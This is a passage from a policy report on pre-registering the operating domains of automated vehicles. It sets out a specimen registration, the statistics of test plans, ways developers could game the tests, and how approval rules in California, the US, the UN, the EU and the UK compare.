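| Boundary | The 36 cells on the attached list, out of a grid of 100. Every cell has numerical limits. Cell 41, for example, is an unprotected left turn on a road with a limit of 31 to 50 km/h, in rain of 0.5 to 4 mm per hour, with the sun more than 6 degrees below the horizon. All other conditions are outside the domain. |
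| Software | Release 7.3, with a cryptographic hash of its files. |
| Failure | Any contact with a person, vehicle or fixed object, or any departure from the roadway. One run through a red light fails the whole test. |
| Threshold | A failure rate below 0.1%, at 95% confidence. |
| Runs | 6,300 simulated runs, 175 per cell, because the developer expects to meet the cells equally often. An outside laboratory draws the starting conditions at random after the date of deposit. |
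| Stopping rule | The release fails at the third failed run. It passes only if the laboratory completes all 6,300 runs with two failures or fewer. |
| Excluded runs | The laboratory discards a run only if the simulator breaks down. It decides this without seeing how the vehicle drove, draws a replacement and reports the number discarded. |
| After a failed test | The result stays on the register. A repaired release or a smaller domain needs a new entry and new runs, and the authority tightens the test to allow for the extra attempt. |

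The limits are numerical because the developer could otherwise argue after a crash that the rain had been heavier than "moderate". ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a common vocabulary, with a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and a format for defining a domain. The hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, so the authority can check later that the laboratory tested the software the developer registered.

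*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) is useful for the failure and threshold entries because it distinguishes prescriptive tests, in which a single failure reveals a design flaw, from tests judged statistically. The red-light rule is prescriptive and the collision rate is statistical. The paper also leaves the acceptable level of risk to regulators, which makes sense here because developers could otherwise choose a threshold they were sure to meet.

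With a simpler plan, the developer could run about 3,000 tests and accept no failures. But a vehicle that fails 0.02% of the time, a fifth of the 0.1% threshold, would have just a 55% chance of passing. With 6,300 runs and up to two failures allowed, its chance rises to 87%, while a vehicle that fails 0.1% of the time still has only a 5% chance. The developer has to choose a plan before the tests, because a developer that sees two failures in 3,000 runs will be tempted to switch to the longer plan.

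The vehicle in the example fails 2% of the time, so it would reach its third failure after about 150 runs on average. A pass would support a claim only about the average failure rate over the 36 cells, since 175 runs without a failure in a single cell leave an upper bound of 1.7% on the failure rate there.

The rule on excluded runs matters because a developer with five failures could otherwise pass by discarding three as equipment faults. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends that a safety case include the complete test matrix for each requirement, with every result, and explain how the developer compiled the matrix and how well it covers the domain. An assessor can then compare the matrix with the registration to see whether any planned runs are missing. The *Aegix Pulse* team kept all its failed attempts and limited in advance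 how many times it could modify the system.

### What developers and researchers already fix in advance

A brief search found no developer that has pre-registered an operational design domain and no paper that proposes doing so. Developers declare domains to some regulators, but they can write the declaration after the tests. The closest practice in the car industry is probably Euro NCAP's, in which the carmaker predicts a result for every cell before Euro NCAP picks the cells to check.

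For vehicles already in service, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues call for some of the same commitments in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper published by NHTSA. They warn that the more driving data a company collects, the more analyses it can try, and it can then report only those that favour it. They want developers and evaluators to publish their benchmarks, such as the human crash rate they will compare against, before the vehicles have driven many miles. The publication should give the research questions, data sources, crash outcomes, method of adjusting for confounding factors and an estimate of when the results will become statistically significant. They also want researchers to choose the period of driving they will analyse before they begin, and to have independent oversight through peer review, access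 for outside analysts or partnerships with credible third parties.

These proposals cover comparisons of crash rates after deployment, and they take the operating domain as given. A company could follow all of them even if it had drawn its domain around the tests its system passed. All five of the paper's authors work for Waymo, and by their account only Waymo has published enough data for such comparisons. Their advice is sound, even though it sets a standard that their employer is well placed to meet.

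A working group that included staff of Waymo, its competitor Cruise, universities and insurers had earlier written *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which makes 15 recommendations for the same kind of study. It requires researchers to state their research questions and where the vehicles drove, and recommends that they explain which outcomes and analyses they left out. For instance, researchers who report only daytime crashes at junctions should explain why they omit other times and places. But the checklist neither requires nor recommends depositing a plan in advance, so researchers can satisfy it with explanations they write after seeing the results.

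In one of the checklist's examples, a comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, 48% of the Waymo crashes involved an estimated change of speed below 1 mph. An analyst free to choose the minimum severity after seeing the counts could roughly halve the crash rate. The working group's remedies are to report the result both ways or to make the choice least favourable to the automated system.

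The American safety standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits attached to particular claims in the safety case. If a developer claims that its cars misjudge the gap to a cyclist less than once in 10,000 encounters, and its fleet does worse in service, the claim is false. Setting such limits before deployment commits a developer much as a registration would, although outsiders can confirm when the limits were set only if they hold a dated copy. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations more broadly, records whether an evaluation's developers left a publicly verifiable plan before they built it, including their criteria for selecting or excluding tasks.

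### Crashes without miles

Checking a registered failure rate against real driving requires knowing how far the vehicles drove. In the United States, companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but not their miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a statement from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, says that only Waymo voluntarily supplies driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate crash rates for the other companies.

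*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the institute's study, covered 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 89 such crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, ten for Zoox and ten for all other companies. Waymo had 64 of its crashes while driving about 50 million miles without a human supervisor. That is 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places. Zoox's ten crashes can't be turned into a rate without its mileage. Over two million miles they would be five per million, worse than the human rate in that study, and over ten million miles they would be one per million, better than Waymo's.

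Total mileage would not be enough to check an operating domain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a comparison per mile is valid only if the benchmark fits the geography, operating conditions and domain. Waymo publishes its miles by small map areas, so outsiders can compare places, but to check limits on weather and light they would also need its miles in rain and in darkness. A registration should therefore commit the developer to reporting its miles in every registered cell, as well as its failures.

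Approval decisions can also lack data. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said of Zoox's plan to run cars without steering wheels that "there really was no data behind the promises" (Associated Press, carried by KIRO 7, 2026).

### Weekly software, tiny domains and trade secrets

Developers who update their software so often that a registration for one release would be out of date before the tests ended can instead register a procedure that also applies to future releases. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes an example with language models. The researchers first tried their protocol on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the datasets, 11 configurations, the exclusion rules, the thresholds and a rule for deciding which future models would count. They then applied the protocol to six eligible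 models released after that date, so they could not have tuned it to those models.

A driving developer could likewise commit to running the specimen test on every release, with the laboratory drawing new runs each time. If a run lasts 30 seconds, 6,300 runs amount to only about 53 hours of simulated driving. The difficulty is that repeated attempts give weak releases more chances to pass by luck. If a developer issues 52 releases a year and each fails 0.1% of runs, two or three will probably pass the test. The authority can spot this if the register keeps every result, because about 49 releases will have failed. By comparison, if each release fails only 0.02% of runs, about seven will fail the test.

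Road data accumulates too slowly to evaluate weekly releases. Scanlon and his co-authors at Waymo note that a version may never drive enough miles for a statistical test, and that nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as a new version. They suggest options such as a rolling window of recent driving that covers several versions.

A developer can also register a trivially narrow domain, such as one straight road on dry afternoons. If the vehicle is safe there, approving it does no harm, and the developer loses most of its business. But the public may take the result as evidence about the vehicle in general. The specimen guards against this by listing the 36 cells as part of a grid of 100, so anyone can see how much the developer left out.

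A developer can game the test more effectively by registering many domains. If it registers 30 and the vehicle fails 0.1% of the time in each, there is a 79% chance that at least one will pass the specimen test. The authority can divide the permitted 5% error among the 30, which raises the requirement from 6,300 runs to about 10,600 for each domain. But it has to know about all 30, so the developer must not be able to withdraw an entry quietly after a bad result.

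Developers who regard the details of their domains as trade secrets can publish a hash of the registration and give the file itself only to the authority. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it has not changed. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a similar deposit for an AI experiment. Before producing any output on a test, the researchers recorded the system, the data files, the scoring program and the hypotheses in a file with their hashes, and then ran the test once. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) cites a more open proposal by Gallitto and colleagues, that developers of medical prediction models publicly deposit a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) before outsiders validate it.

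Hashes alone do not stop cheating, because a developer could deposit hashes of 100 boundaries, run its tests and then reveal only a boundary within which the system did well. The authority therefore needs to receive every file at the time of deposit, or at least count the deposits and require the developer to reveal all of them. Secrecy also prevents the public from judging how narrow the domain is, although customers can soon work out where a robotaxi service runs once it opens.

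### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Some methodologists hold that pre-registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid inference, and for operating domains they are right on both counts. Pre-registration is unnecessary because the date when engineers write down a boundary does not change what the vehicle did. Rubin's defence of data reuse depends on whether two results are independent, not on which one a researcher thought of first. Under the method of Cheng and colleagues, engineers may even choose the boundary after the test runs are complete, provided they never open the logs of runs inside it.

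An authority that receives the complete logs can also do without a registration in some cases. It can see how many cells the developer started with and use the number of cells with exactly one failure to estimate the true failure rate. Registration is most useful when the authority can't be sure the logs are complete. Even the sealed-log method needs someone to vouch that the logs stayed sealed, and a dated deposit of each cut, made before the engineers opened the next logs, would be good evidence of that.

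Registration is not sufficient because a developer can register a bad test. The team that ran 0.01% of its tests in road works could have deposited that plan with a notary, followed it exactly and still reported a failure rate one-tenth of the rate on the road. Registration also would not fix a simulator that makes pedestrians too easy to see, or a grid with no category for school buses. A registry that only records dates will not catch such mistakes, but an expert who reads the plan before the tests may notice that road works are nearly absent when they are still easy to add.

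### Amending and expanding a registered domain

Plans go wrong, so a register has to allow amendments. An amendment does no statistical harm if nobody who influenced it has seen the certifying results. *Don't Pick a Winner* reports that its researchers amended the plan for their third test after finding a flaw in their measurements while working on other data. They recorded that they had not read any answer, score or output file from that test, and had looked only at build statistics and the progress of the computing jobs. A driving-system developer should make the same kind of statement with every amendment.

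Software can enforce part of this. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), on neural networks that learn to represent fluids, describes code that opened a sealed test set only if the researchers had committed the plan and left it unmodified. They opened each set once. They made one amendment, seven minutes after the first plan, following two brief trial runs and before any evaluation. Two of the committed plans still had "DRAFT" in their status lines, and the researchers left it there rather than edit the files. A register for driving domains should work the same way, with corrections added below the original text.

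When a vehicle shows a new danger in service, the developer should be able to shrink its domain at once, as Waymo did on the day one of its cars reached a flooded road. However, the developer can't use the old test to claim a lower failure rate for the smaller domain. Suppose the vehicle passed the specimen test with two failures, both in cell 41, and the developer then removes that cell. The test showed that the 36 cells' failure rates average less than 0.1%, so they add up to less than 3.6%. In the worst case, all of that belongs to the remaining 35 cells, so the test supports an upper bound of about 0.103% for them, not the 0.049% calculated from their 6,125 clean runs alone. The same reasoning works for any set of cells the developer keeps. If it keeps 18, the bound is 0.2% even if none of them had a failure, and it needs new runs to claim anything lower.

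A developer that expands the domain needs new runs in the added cells and must not pool them with the old ones. If it adds four cells with 25 clean runs in each, the total rises to 6,400 runs and still appears to meet the threshold. But a vehicle that fails 1% of the time in the new cells has a 37% chance of completing those 100 runs without a failure. If the four cells make up a tenth of its driving, they alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, the entire permitted amount. The developer should register the four cells as a separate domain and test them to the same standard, with 6,300 runs, or 1,575 per cell. If the expansion comes with a new software release, the developer must also retest the original 36 cells.

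Expansion can also change the benchmark for road data. The Waymo paper cites a study of a driverless service in San Francisco, where human drivers in the early testing areas crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, the service drove more in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30% above the county's. A developer that registers a larger domain should therefore register a new benchmark with it. Under the old benchmark, a good vehicle could look worse after the expansion, and a later retreat to quiet streets could make a poor one look better.

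## What approval rules require

A developer that voluntarily registers the boundary of its operating domain still decides which domain to register, when to register it and whether to mention the registration after a bad result. An approval authority can take those decisions away. How far it has done so depends on whether the developer must fix the domain before the certifying tests, whether the certifying data must be separate from the data used to set the boundary, and whether anyone outside the developer chooses any of the tests.

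### Which authority decides what

In the United States, no single authority approves an automated vehicle. Car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, none of which covers automated driving yet. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, expects the agency to develop the first one that does by the end of the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. A robotaxi with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal approval of its software or operating domain. NHTSA acts after vehicles are on the road, through investigations and recalls.

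Zoox needed an exemption because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, and some federal standards require human controls. NHTSA found the vehicle as safe as an equivalent one that meets the waived standards and granted the exemption on 29 July 2026, about two weeks after the company's smoke recall. Morrison told Reuters that Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the next two years. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) gives the limit as 2,500 in total over the two years, but the Reuters version fits the federal statute, which caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of the areas where its vehicles drive.

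The exemption does not certify an operating domain. NHTSA compared a vehicle without human controls to one that has them, and Morrison said the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would behave appropriately. The circularity objection does not arise at the federal level, but only because no federal rule requires proof that a vehicle is safe in its domain.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions automated vehicles may drive, under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles. For heavy vehicles, the total is a million miles, according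 to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

A company cannot charge passengers under a testing permit, and California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a DMV permit does not replace any other licence. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses commercial passenger carriers, decides whether a company may sell rides. To sell rides in California, Zoox therefore needs the federal exemption for the vehicle, the DMV's permit for the roads and conditions, and the commission's permit for the service. Local emergency officials can temporarily close an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

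Most European countries and Japan use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle model before anyone may sell it. UN Regulation 157 applies this to automated lane keeping, a motorway feature that drives while a person stays ready to take over. EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles.

A broader UN regulation, on automated driving systems in general, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted to adopt it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026; UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Under a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), the countries in the type-approval agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, probably as number 185.

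In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running from the second half of 2027.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It will apply to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. At a UN working party meeting in January, a Chinese representative said the national rules follow the draft of a parallel UN text for countries without type approval and add more detailed provisions. The United States said at the same meeting that it would publish the draft text for public comment. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the meeting record.

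### When the developer has to fix its domain

California uses SAE's definition of the operating domain, which depends on the system's design. Before testing a vehicle on public roads, a company must test it under controlled conditions that simulate each intended domain as closely as practicable. The company therefore needs a domain in mind from the start. But its safety case does not have to describe that domain until the company applies for driverless testing, by which time it may have driven 50,000 miles or more with safety drivers.

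The company identifies its operating domain again when it applies for deployment. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to list the common conditions in which the vehicles cannot operate or are "unable to operate reliably", and a company usually learns about unreliability by testing. California therefore lets the company narrow a domain defined by the vehicles' design based on its own test results.

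The department has two descriptions of the domain, written at different times. If the driverless-testing application includes heavy rain and the deployment application does not, an official who compares them can see what the company dropped. The deployment rules don't require that comparison.

After approval, a company must submit an amended application before it adds an area or a type of road, removes a restricted condition, changes its days or hours, or raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. A new automation level or vehicle model also requires an amended application. A company can add a restriction without one, so it can react to a danger as quickly as Waymo did when it excluded roads at risk of flooding.

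The list also omits some changes that affect safety. A company can raise its maximum speed from 35 to 50 mph without an amendment, although this roughly doubles braking distance. It can also release new software without one. Waymo's August 2025 software release, after which its cars drove past stopped school buses, changed none of the seven listed items.

UN Regulation 157 allows drivers to use automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Within those limits, the manufacturer declares the system's operating domain. *First principles for the definition of the ODD*, a 2022 paper from a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes the regulation's definition of the domain as specific operating conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". A manufacturer's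 test results do not change those boundaries, but the manufacturer could still exclude dusk or heavy rain because its car performed badly in those conditions.

*First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), from the French directorate DGITM, observes that engineers refine the domain throughout validation, and that defining it by what the system can do makes it "endogenous", or dependent on the system. The directorate mainly worries that such domains are hard to standardise, since each manufacturer would describe the world in terms of what its own sensors can recognise. It also expects manufacturers to treat those abilities as trade secrets.

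The directorate proposes to leave hazards, such as a child running into the road, and the system's responses to them out of the domain's description, which would also limit circularity. The domain would then consist mainly of fixed features such as road layout, together with visibility and traffic density. French law already defines highly automated driving as the ability to respond to any hazard within the domain. If manufacturers could exclude hazards, the directorate argues, a driver could not predict when the car would hand back control.

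Under this proposal, a manufacturer whose system fails a test in which a car edges into a roundabout at an awkward angle cannot exclude only that situation from the operating domain. It would have to exclude roundabouts, or a combination of conditions such as roundabouts at dusk in dense traffic. Like the ranked list of cells, this restriction leaves manufacturers fewer ways to draw the domain around failures.

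French law also separates a system's technical domain from its field of use, which consists of particular routes or areas and must stay within the technical domain. An operator can therefore choose a route after the manufacturer has fixed the technical domain, and that route may contain conditions that nobody considered when defining the domain.

The British Act sets separate conditions for design and performance. A vehicle satisfies the self-driving test only if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. An authorisation covers stated locations and circumstances, which serve as the operating domain. Under this wording, a failure in an authorised place counts against the vehicle, and the company cannot claim that the place was outside the domain. The Act does not settle whether the company must name those places before it tests there.

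### Whether old passes can count again

California's staged permits could separate the data used to draw a boundary from the data used to test it, without the rules mentioning circularity. A company could draw its boundary from 50,000 miles with safety drivers, file it with the application for driverless testing, and then drive another 50,000 miles inside it without safety drivers. If neither the boundary nor the software changed, the second 50,000 miles would be held-out data.

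The rules allow a company to redraw the domain during driverless testing, apply for deployment in the reduced domain, and support its safety case with results from both stages of testing. The application must include the number of test miles driven in the domain it describes, so miles in conditions the company has since dropped do not count toward that number.

California's rules for reporting failures are broader than its rules for reporting miles. The company must submit its federal collision reports from the previous year and every hard-braking event on public roads in the previous 12 months that meets the department's definition, whether or not it happened inside the final domain. If a company does badly in rain in January, excludes rain in March and applies in June, its application will contain no miles in rain but will include the collisions and hard braking that happened there. An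 official who asks why will learn that the company excluded rain. If the company waits until the following February to apply, the January events drop out of the application.

The test mileage is weak evidence about crash rates. In the insurance institute's study of Waymo, human drivers in the same places had, per million miles, about four crashes of the kind drivers ordinarily report to the police. A vehicle with the same rate would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash, and a vehicle with five times that rate would have a 37% chance. By the rule of three, if a vehicle has no such crashes in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on its rate is 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate. The test miles are more useful for finding common problems, such as junctions where the vehicle keeps braking hard.

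The miles must also cover the intended domain "throughout", but for light vehicles the rules set no minimum for any single condition. A company could drive 49,000 miles in dry weather and 1,000 in rain. The corresponding rule for heavy trucks also requires testing in all the conditions where the system is intended to operate, which is clearer about coverage but still sets no amounts.

An amendment for light vehicles requires another 25,000 test miles, again throughout the intended domain. If a company adds snow to a domain that already covers all other conditions, the rules do not set how many of those miles must be in snow.

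Under the type-approval rules, it is harder to tell whether a manufacturer can reuse earlier passed tests as evidence, because it submits the evidence as part of a larger argument. The Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the new UN regulation said that it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria. This approach makes sense for systems too varied for one test, but a manufacturer can use the same test runs in its safety case both to justify the boundary of the operating domain and to show that the system is safe inside it.

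EU Regulation 2022/1426 combines performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's own documents. According to its fifth recital, those documents must demonstrate freedom from unreasonable risk in the "relevant scenarios". The recital does not specify whether the documents may rely on the same results that determined which scenarios were relevant.

### Who chooses the tests

In California, the company chooses which tests to run. The department must approve a complete application if the company has "conducted testing necessary to satisfy the department" that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The company also certifies that, based on its own results, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe. The department may ask for more information and consult outside experts about the safety case. Because it decides what testing is necessary, it might be able to insist on a particular test,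 but the provisions on reviewing applications contain no procedure for choosing or running one. The experts can find gaps in the company's evidence but have no stated power to run tests to fill them.

Type-approval authorities have more power here because UN Regulation 157 requires a set of physical tests and lets the technical service, which tests on the authority's behalf, choose the parameters of each one. A manufacturer knows the tests will include a vehicle cutting in, but it doesn't know the exact speed and gap.

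The EU rules also involve tests that the authority conducts, and the European Commission (2025) has published guidance on these tests and on the operating domain. According to DGITM (2025), both the EU regulation and the UN's work combine wide coverage of foreseeable situations with about ten essential scenarios that must be tested. These scenarios are common to every use, so a manufacturer can hardly avoid them by narrowing its domain. But they are also public, so it can prepare for them, and they leave nearly all unusual conditions untested.

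The new UN regulation adds confirmatory testing, in which the assessor runs tests after reviewing the manufacturer's. How well this guards against circularity depends on what the assessor may test, and in April 2026 delegates were still debating the explanation of the paragraph on confirmatory testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal under which the assessor could choose scenarios using the system description and the safety case's claims. The tests could be inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it, and could be run in simulation. Tests outside the boundary would show whether the vehicle detects that it has left the domain.

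One of two SAE proposals describes confirmatory testing as a check that the manufacturer's own testing was accurate, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor who only reruns the manufacturer's scenarios can discover invented or careless results, but not that an honest manufacturer kept only the conditions in which its vehicle passed, because the vehicle will probably pass there again.

SAE's other proposal would help more. It would let assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, ask for tests of them, and vary the conditions of existing tests to see whether the evidence is representative. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the manufacturer would run these tests under agreed protocols, so it would still have some influence over how they were done, but it would no longer be the only one deciding what to test.

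These were proposals for a guidance document, and the draft of 15 May explains the regulation without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority's power to search for missing scenarios must therefore come from the regulation. Two authorities could apply the same text and differ in how thoroughly they search. A manufacturer would then have a reason to seek approval from the more lenient one, because the countries in the agreement recognise one another's approvals.

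### Permission to drive where testing continues

If a company defines its operating domain by the tests its vehicle passed, its permit covers only places where the vehicle has done well. Waymo's latest permission in California covers more than that. In August 2026, the utilities commission approved a letter Waymo had filed in January, allowing the company to offer rides across 18 counties, including places as far apart as San Diego and Sacramento. A Waymo spokesperson said the company was preparing to launch in San Diego and "continuing to validate its technology in Sacramento", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*.

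The approved area was therefore larger than the area where Waymo considered its validation complete. This is the opposite of circularity, because the boundary was set before all the local evidence was in. Tests in Sacramento, which is on the approved list, can still go badly, and a failure there would occur inside the permitted domain.

The drawback is that the company decides when the evidence is good enough. Waymo said that its own safety framework would guide a gradual expansion. The commission approves the passenger service, and the DMV must separately approve the area where the vehicles drive. A company seeking such an expansion under the April rules would need 25,000 new test miles, or about 1,400 per county if it spread them evenly over 18 counties. It could drive all of them with a person behind the wheel. If the vehicles then prove dangerous, the DMV can restrict the area, the types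 of road or the weather in which they may drive. It lifts the restriction once the company's data satisfy it that the problem is solved.

Waymo may need only modest further validation. It has driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver and estimates that it has 94% fewer collisions causing serious injury than human drivers. But it drove most of those miles elsewhere, and its advantage has varied widely between cities. An authority could approve the whole area but let each city open only after the company passes a test it registered before starting work there. That would keep the advantage of drawing the boundary in advance and leave the company less room to decide for itself that a city is ready.

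### The regimes compared

"Unclear" in the table marks a point that the provisions and official explanations described here leave open.

| Regime | Must the domain be fixed before the certifying tests? | Must certifying data be separate from boundary data? | Does an outsider choose tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Partly. The safety case describes it from driverless testing on, but the company can narrow it before deployment | No | No. The department may consult experts about the safety case |
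| California utilities commission | The DMV approves the driving domain | Unclear | Unclear |
| US federal rules, most vehicles | No domain to approve | No certifying tests of automated driving | No. NHTSA investigates after deployment |
| US federal exemption for Zoox | No. Zoox must publish maps of where it operates | The finding covers the waived standards, not driving in a domain | Unclear |
| UN Regulation 157 | Partly. The regulation fixes the outer limits and the manufacturer declares the rest | Unclear | Yes. The technical service selects test parameters |
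| UN regulation on automated driving systems (not yet in force) | Unclear | Unclear | Partly. Assessors run confirmatory tests, but their freedom to look for missing scenarios is unclear |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Unclear | Unclear | Partly. The authority conducts tests, and about ten scenarios are compulsory |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Unclear. An authorisation names locations and circumstances, but the Act does not fix the order | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
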